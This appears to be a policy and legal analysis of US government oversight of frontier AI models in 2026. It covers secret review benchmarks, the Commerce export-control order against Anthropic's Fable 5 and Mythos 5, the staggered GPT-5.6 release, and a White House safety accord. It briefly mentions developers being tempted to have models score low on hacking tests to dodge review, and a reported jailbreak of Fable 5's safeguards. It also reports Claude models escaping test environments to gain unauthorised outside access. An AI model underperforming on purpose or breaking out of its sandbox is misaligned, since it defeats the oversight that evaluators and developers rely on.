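The NSA has good reasons to keep its tests secret. The problems in a hacking benchmark may include unpatched flaws or methods the agency itself uses, and publishing them could help attackers. Developers could also train their models on the published problems until the scores no longer reflected real ability. They would be tempted to aim for low scores, because a model that fails the tests avoids the review.

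Similar reasoning could justify withholding the names of some trusted partners. A public list of organisations with an unreleased hacking model would show foreign spies where to try to steal it.

But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish a threshold. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials publish limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, but keep their assessment methods classified. For AI, they could publish a threshold for training computation or describe the abilities that trigger a review. Developers could then estimate before training whether to expect a review. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that under the present arrangement, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public has no chance to comment on the criteria.

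Companies design products to stay just within a published limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip, and a developer can add dangerous skills through later training that uses little computing power. De Mooy accepts these weaknesses, and would use the number only as a first screen alongside tests of what the model can do. Some developers below the limit would still face an unexpected review, but far fewer would have to guess whether they would be reviewed.

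These arguments for secrecy do not extend to the framework's procedures. An attacker learns nothing useful from how long a review takes, which office conducts it or how to challenge a decision. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that the order classifies only the benchmark. It also quotes a White House official who did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may still be learning how to review models and need to adjust the terms quickly. That would be a reason to publish a provisional text and revise it, but not to withhold for months a document that some competitors have already discussed with the White House.

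Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because outsiders who suspect that officials treated two developers differently need to know which rule the officials applied to each. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical examples. In one, the government names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In the other, Trump blocks one company's model but approves a model from a rival in which his family has invested. If a rejected company accused officials of bias, the officials could not cite published criteria to show that they had been fair.

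De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. Published assessments would have given outside researchers at least some evidence of how officials judged different developers.

### Who gains from discretion

Small developers worry that the secrecy helps their larger rivals. Semafor reported fears that companies outside the August briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that only the big companies have read the rules. Some people who usually want less regulation also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome"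 than Biden's policy.

Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" goes further and argues that large developers may prefer official discretion to a law. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how governments gain power by controlling access to a crucial part of a network. Here the chokepoint is early access to the newest models. If the White House and a few developers decide together who gets it, the White House can reward its allies and the developers can protect their lead. Discretion lets a well-connected company negotiate, while a statute would bind it on the same terms as its rivals.

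There is some evidence for this. The order provides for designing the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the order, and on the same day the company published a policy paper that also implied a network of government-approved partners. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection as trusted partners, which is sensible because there are no published criteria to meet.

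Other evidence counts against this theory. Technology executives helped to delay the order in May, which they had little reason to do if they expected to profit from it. The framework, as reported, applies only to closed models at the frontier, so review delays mostly affect the largest developers. OpenAI also planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations. Just Security replies that mandatory rules would only entrench the same companies, but this makes the theory hard to test, because it treats both support for binding rules and opposition to them as supporting evidence.

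Just Security itself says that large companies gain from discretion only while they are confident of their access and influence, so the argument also depends on that confidence. Anthropic had commented on the draft framework, but it had little reason to be confident after its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

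## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying AI model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and Mythos 5 has fewer.

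Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to let foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. In response, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer by Friday night. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. HSF Kramer points out that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

### From launch to shutdown

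A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given government officials Fable 5's release date several times and that they had not objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Officials were already unhappy about who could use the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5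 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

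The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. Eastern call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's officials argued on the calls that the finding was minor and that other models could do the same things.

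Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

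Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline until he withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and it returned to the public on 1 July.

### Why a ban on foreign users became a shutdown for everyone

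Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not require the company to withdraw either model. A breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

The words "wherever located" refer to deemed exports. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Sharing the technology with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa therefore counts as exporting it to Canada. If she becomes a permanent resident, she no longer counts as a foreign person, and her employer can share the technology with her freely.

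The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users in other countries. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whose help it might have needed to fix the safeguards.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic could have applied for a licence through the Bureau of Industry and Security's online system. But that system was designed for exporters who know their customers and was little help to a company serving the general public. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, so it might be able to keep American users online if Commerce issued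 a similar order.

The shutdown probably did not surprise officials, who had demanded earlier that day that Anthropic take both models down. Commerce's export powers do not include a general power to recall a dangerous product, but the department got the same result by controlling exports so broadly that no public service could comply.

### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce sends an is-informed letter privately, and the new licence requirement applies immediately, without public comment. The letter to Anthropic was to stay in force until the bureau revised or cancelled it in another letter.

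Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They often precede a public rule. A chipmaker that receives one can usually comply by holding back some shipments and continuing the rest of its business. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign customer.

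Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was issued without interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Commerce therefore needed less formal agreement from other departments to cut off all of Anthropic's foreign users than it would normally seek before granting a licence for one of them.

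One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to an export-control expert, the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the same section required and, if not, on what basis he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

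The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that concern. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

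The risk of evasion does not explain why Commerce needed to restrict every Canadian. Commerce could argue that spies rarely give their real location, so a Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a ban limited to China by using an account registered in Canada. That is a fair reason to look beyond the listed countries, but the same officer could also borrow an American's account, which the order did not restrict.

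### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone uses Fable 5, their question goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the weights stay on the server. To call this an export, Commerce has to identify what crossed the border. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights, the answers and access to the running model as candidates.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company could have kept serving the public.

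The models' answers are a more promising basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped a foreign user build such a tool could therefore be an export. On this theory, however, most of Fable 5's answers, such as recipes and translations, are not controlled, because they do not help anyone build a hacking tool. The letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help to make.

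On remote access, the bureau's past advice counts against the order. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

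The deemed-export rule causes a further difficulty because it applies when a company "releases" technology or source code. The bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. For a release to occur, users have to learn something about the technology itself, and a user of Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code.

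Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of a model, access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as a release when object code does not, since copying from either is laborious.

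The comparison works better for a single user than for a laboratory sending millions of questions, because Commerce could reasonably treat large-scale distillation as a transfer of technology. That would justify limits on unusually heavy use or on known laboratories, but not a ban on a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract.

Legal experts differed on how weak the order was. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein found a "facially plausible" framework for the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who could draw on the letter, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter seems to have made the government's case harder to defend, because it showed that Commerce had targeted the models as a whole while relying on a provision about particular countries.

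### What a court could review

A weak legal basis matters less if courts cannot review it. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have challenged the order under that act as arbitrary and capricious, an argument that had helped it against the Pentagon.

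A company can still ask a court to stop an official who acts entirely outside the law. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The Export Control Reform Act does not clearly exclude remote use from what counts as an export. A judge might think Commerce had misread the Act but still find the mistake not extreme enough to justify intervening.

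Constitutional claims are more promising because Congress has to speak very clearly to keep them out of court. Anthropic could have made at least three:

- **Retaliation.** Anthropic could have argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements, as Judge Lin later found in the Pentagon case. The evidence would have been thinner. Lin relied heavily on hostile posts by the officials who gave the orders, but Lutnick's letter contained no insults. Pete Hegseth did celebrate the order, and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic, but he did not issue it.
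- **Freedom of speech.** Earlier courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Fable 5's users do not receive its code, so a challenge would more naturally concern its answers. This would put Commerce in an awkward position. If it said that the answers were the export, it would be requiring a licence to send people information, which courts view with great suspicion. If it said that the model was the export, it would have to explain how a user receives the model.
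- **Due process.** Anthropic received no written evidence and, by its own account, 90 minutes' warning. Commerce would have replied that it could not wait because the model was already public. The two courts in the Pentagon case disagreed about how much urgency excuses, so the result might have depended on where Anthropic sued.

Anthropic did not sue. HSF Kramer thinks negotiation may have been faster, and Anthropic got both models back in less than three weeks. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company with developers in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also accused the government of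 exceeding its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The emergency powers law has an exception for "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5's answers qualified.

Legion dropped its case once access returned, so no judge ruled on these questions. Commerce might have ended the case anyway by withdrawing the order. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an arms exporter challenged the State Department's policy of refusing it licences. The department dropped the policy during the appeal, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Judges sometimes make an exception if the government is likely to repeat what it did, and Legion could have pointed to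 Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Even so, an order that lasts 18 days will often end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

### The conditions for lifting the order

Lutnick ended the order in stages. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, to organisations on an attached list, and to those organisations' foreign employees. He wrote that he had considered the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

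The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had represented Legion, lists the three commitments that Lutnick said Anthropic had made. Anthropic published a longer list the same day, and the two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
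| Detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and give officials its new safeguards to test |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and help develop a voluntary industry standard |
| Report malicious activity | Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
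| No equivalent | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government |

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

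Only some of these commitments deal with the reported flaw. Early access to future models has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe in June, though it might help officials find the next problem before release. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years, so it may have conceded less than it seems.

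Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick did not say how he would judge a breach, and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic now has to satisfy the government on matters as open-ended as "protocols and standards", with no published test for whether it has. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed in Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks earlier.

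### A security response or leverage

The government faced a real danger. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. The warning came from a company that had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and therefore had little financial reason to exaggerate. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the administration was addressing "real policy problems", though in an ad hoc way. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort, and Sacks denied that it had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

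The order's short duration also supports this reading. Commerce held daily talks and restored access once Anthropic had new safeguards. A government that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept its best models offline for months while the company prepared to go public. Commerce also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

Anthropic's strongest evidence against the order is that, in its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do everything that Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If so, banning foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep these capabilities from Chinese intelligence, which could get them from a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents.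 More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

This comparison shows only that the reported method released little that was dangerous. A better method might release much more, and Anthropic says that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. He notes that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. One official seemed to take that view, telling Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

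If the underlying ability was the problem, the order's timing is strange. Officials had known about Mythos since April. According to sources close to Anthropic, they had also known Fable 5's release date and raised no objection. They could have imposed a licence requirement before the launch. Blocking one method would not have solved the problem either, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the same abilities behind its safeguards.

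It is also odd that the order covered Mythos 5, because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was supposed to have fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The earlier dispute about those partners explains why Mythos 5 was included better than Amazon's report does. It would also explain why Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence and why he first restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. If this is right, officials had a security reason for the order, but their main concern was not the one Anthropic thought it was addressing.

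Some evidence suggests that the government also used the order as leverage over Anthropic. The administration had called the company "woke" and was still fighting it in court. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This remark suggests that Anthropic's attitude mattered as well as the model, though a regulator may properly act when a company ignores a danger. Lutnick addressed both letters easing the order to Tom Brown, a co-founder, instead of to Amodei, with whom officials had clashed. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

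The evidence fits a mixed motive better than EFF's view that the order continued the government's retaliation against Anthropic. Officials had reasons to worry about Mythos before Amazon called, but they also distrusted the company, which probably made them less willing to wait for an explanation. McGuire suspected that the same thing might never happen to OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's experience that month partly supports his suspicion, since officials asked it to stagger a release but did not send it an order backed by criminal penalties. However, OpenAI had agreed to their request, and its model was not yet on sale.

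Kessler's testimony does not settle whether the order was a response to a defect in Fable 5 or to the model's capability. He told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation handled such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, that same office thought even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible if officials believed that no safeguard was good enough for a model this capable, but they are harder to reconcile if the order was about a defect.

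The government's evaluation would show whether officials tested GPT-5.5 and other models the same way, whether they were more worried about the jailbreak or about Glasswing's partners, and what changed between 12 and 30 June. The four House members asked about most of this. In the Pentagon case, a lawsuit forced the government to produce Emil Michael's four-page memorandum, and two courts could at least argue about what it meant. Nobody has obtained the equivalent document from Commerce, because the only lawsuit that might have forced its release ended when Fable 5 became available again.

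## Requests and pledges without a legal order

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because officials asked it to. They did not issue an order like the one Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. Without the text of an order for lawyers to review, OpenAI had to judge for itself how free it was to refuse.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 24 June, Altman told staff that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. He said this was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly, a person familiar with the meeting told The Information.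 The request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for dangers before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI's preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies. On the same day, Lutnick let more than 100 American organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. Officials were therefore helping to decide who could use the newest models of two rival developers. They relied on a legal order in Anthropic's case and only on the company's agreement in OpenAI's.

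Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the 20 companies. MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean officials only received a list. But Axios reported that the government had approved the participants, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that customers needed government clearance first. TechSpot adds that approval was case by case and that the criteria were unclear. A clearance requirement would have given the government a veto over OpenAI's choice of customers, while receiving a list would not.

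Companies sometimes choose a limited preview without being pressured. Anthropic did so for Mythos in April, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber. This time, OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, and the request clearly changed its plans. Altman called the change "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and the company said publicly that it would have preferred another kind of release.

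The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 further during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public could use the model from Thursday. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), published on 8 July, the administration had given the company the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

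A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the reports that officials cleared the first customers one by one, because the choice of customers is part of a release's scope.

Officials apparently kept this role after the launch. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding who got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. Officials exercised this control through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that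 the White House had announced three days earlier. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

The arrangement may well be voluntary for the developers, but a bank that wants early access has no choice if officials keep it off the list. The bank may never learn whether the developer or the government turned it down.

The government has a reason to want a veto. Developers lack access to government intelligence, so they cannot easily check whether a partner has ties to China. Officials suspected one organisation on Anthropic's Mythos list of having such ties.

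### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In December, newspapers reported a request that went further, because it concerned what companies may study. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a very large number. A much faster way to solve such a problem would weaken every system that relies on it, and replacing those systems can take years.

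The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA made the request some weeks earlier and also wanted each company to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. According to the article, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had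 paused.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models, and said they had promptly told the government. They neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

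The companies also defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as a rejection of calls to keep American AI companies out of the field.

Some of the companies' actions resemble what the NSA reportedly wanted, since restricting access to the findings also limits who can build on them. But the resemblance is little evidence that the companies acted at the NSA's request, because a careful laboratory would restrict access to such a discovery without being asked. The companies also said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

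The NSA disputes the reports and said on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This does not fully settle what happened, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe that it was not slowing AI as a whole. Without the text of a request or a reply, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies refused, paused and later resumed, or are still holding back part of the work.

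### When a request counts as coercion

American officials may ask a private company for almost anything, and newspapers have long received such requests. The Bush White House asked The New York Times not to publish a story about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, and the paper held it for about a year. The Times published the story in December 2005 despite the President's objections, and the government did not prosecute.

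The Constitution limits requests that carry a threat. In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or punish a bookseller, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them of its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies.

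The state argued that the commission had only given advice, which the wholesaler was free to ignore. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because people do not lightly ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. It looked at how the system worked in practice and found that the state was censoring books without any of the protections of a criminal trial.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved a regulator with much more power, Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's banks and insurers. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped providing cover to gun groups. The case had not reached trial, so the Supreme Court had to assume this was true. It held unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim. A request becomes coercive if, in context, a person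 could reasonably understand it as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

Courts commonly look at four factors, none of which is decisive alone. The table applies them to the two requests.

| Factor | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | A request, with reported support for a wider launch soon | A request, according to reports that the NSA disputes |
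| Power over the company | The Commerce Department could impose an export control | The NSA does not regulate research, but it decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers |
| Whether the company perceived a threat | Altman told staff that agreeing was the best path to a wide release | The companies publicly argued against slowing research |
| Any mention of consequences | None reported, though the order against Anthropic was still in force | None reported |

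OpenAI could have reasonably argued that the June request was coercive. The Office of the National Cyber Director cannot license models, but Rhode Island's commission could not punish booksellers either. Officials did not need to remind Altman that another part of the same administration had just forced two models off the market. One of them, Fable 5, was still offline when OpenAI opened its preview.

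The government would have had a decent answer. OpenAI had discussed the model with officials for weeks, and the company said they supported a broad release if testing raised no concerns. Altman may have thought a launch would go more smoothly after the tests. A company's fear of being treated as its rival was is also weaker evidence of a threat than the bargain Vullo allegedly offered in private.

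Even a clear threat might not have violated the First Amendment. In both precedents, officials disliked the message, which was indecency in one case and support for gun rights in the other. With GPT-5.6, officials were worried about what people might do with the model's help, and there is no sign that anyone in the administration objected to the content of its answers. A court would also have to decide whether delaying a model restricts speech at all, which is unsettled.

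The speech argument is stronger in the cryptography case, because a mathematician who publishes a proof is communicating ideas. Courts treat an official ban on publication as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. But the NSA reportedly asked the companies to stop research, which is less clearly speech than publishing is, and the companies had their own reasons to keep quiet about a way to attack the internet.

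The evidence of a threat is also weaker there. Anthropic was still in litigation with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so it had more reason than most companies to take a polite request as a warning. Yet two days after the New York Times story, it joined OpenAI in publicly defending the research. Frightened companies don't usually do that, although it does not prove that the companies felt free to refuse.

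A company that gives in to officials will rarely sue them, because a lawsuit would damage the relationship it was trying to protect. Other affected parties can sometimes sue, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books* after the commission sent notices to distributors. A firm that officials kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview might also have tried to sue.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would have made a legal challenge harder. Two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the pressure was coercive, because the challengers had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and a likely future injury. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, which would have made such a link easier to prove. But the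 preview lasted only 13 days, so an excluded firm would almost certainly have gained access before a judge could rule.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is easier to assess than either request because Trump posted its text on Truth Social. On 29 September, the day of the signing, he told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In December the White House listed SpaceX as the sixth company in place of xAI.

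The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The monitoring covers the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways, which had already happened at three of them. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

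The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House published a schedule that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The schedule matches the Accord's four layers of control as follows.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
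| A team that checks the controls | Form the team | No further step |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire the auditor | No further step |
| An independent committee of the board | No step | Aim to meet and review compliance |

A company that misses one of these dates faces no penalty under the Accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Ordinary law might still apply in an extreme case, such as a firm falsely advertising an independent audit, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A firm that openly admitted it was late would probably not face such action.

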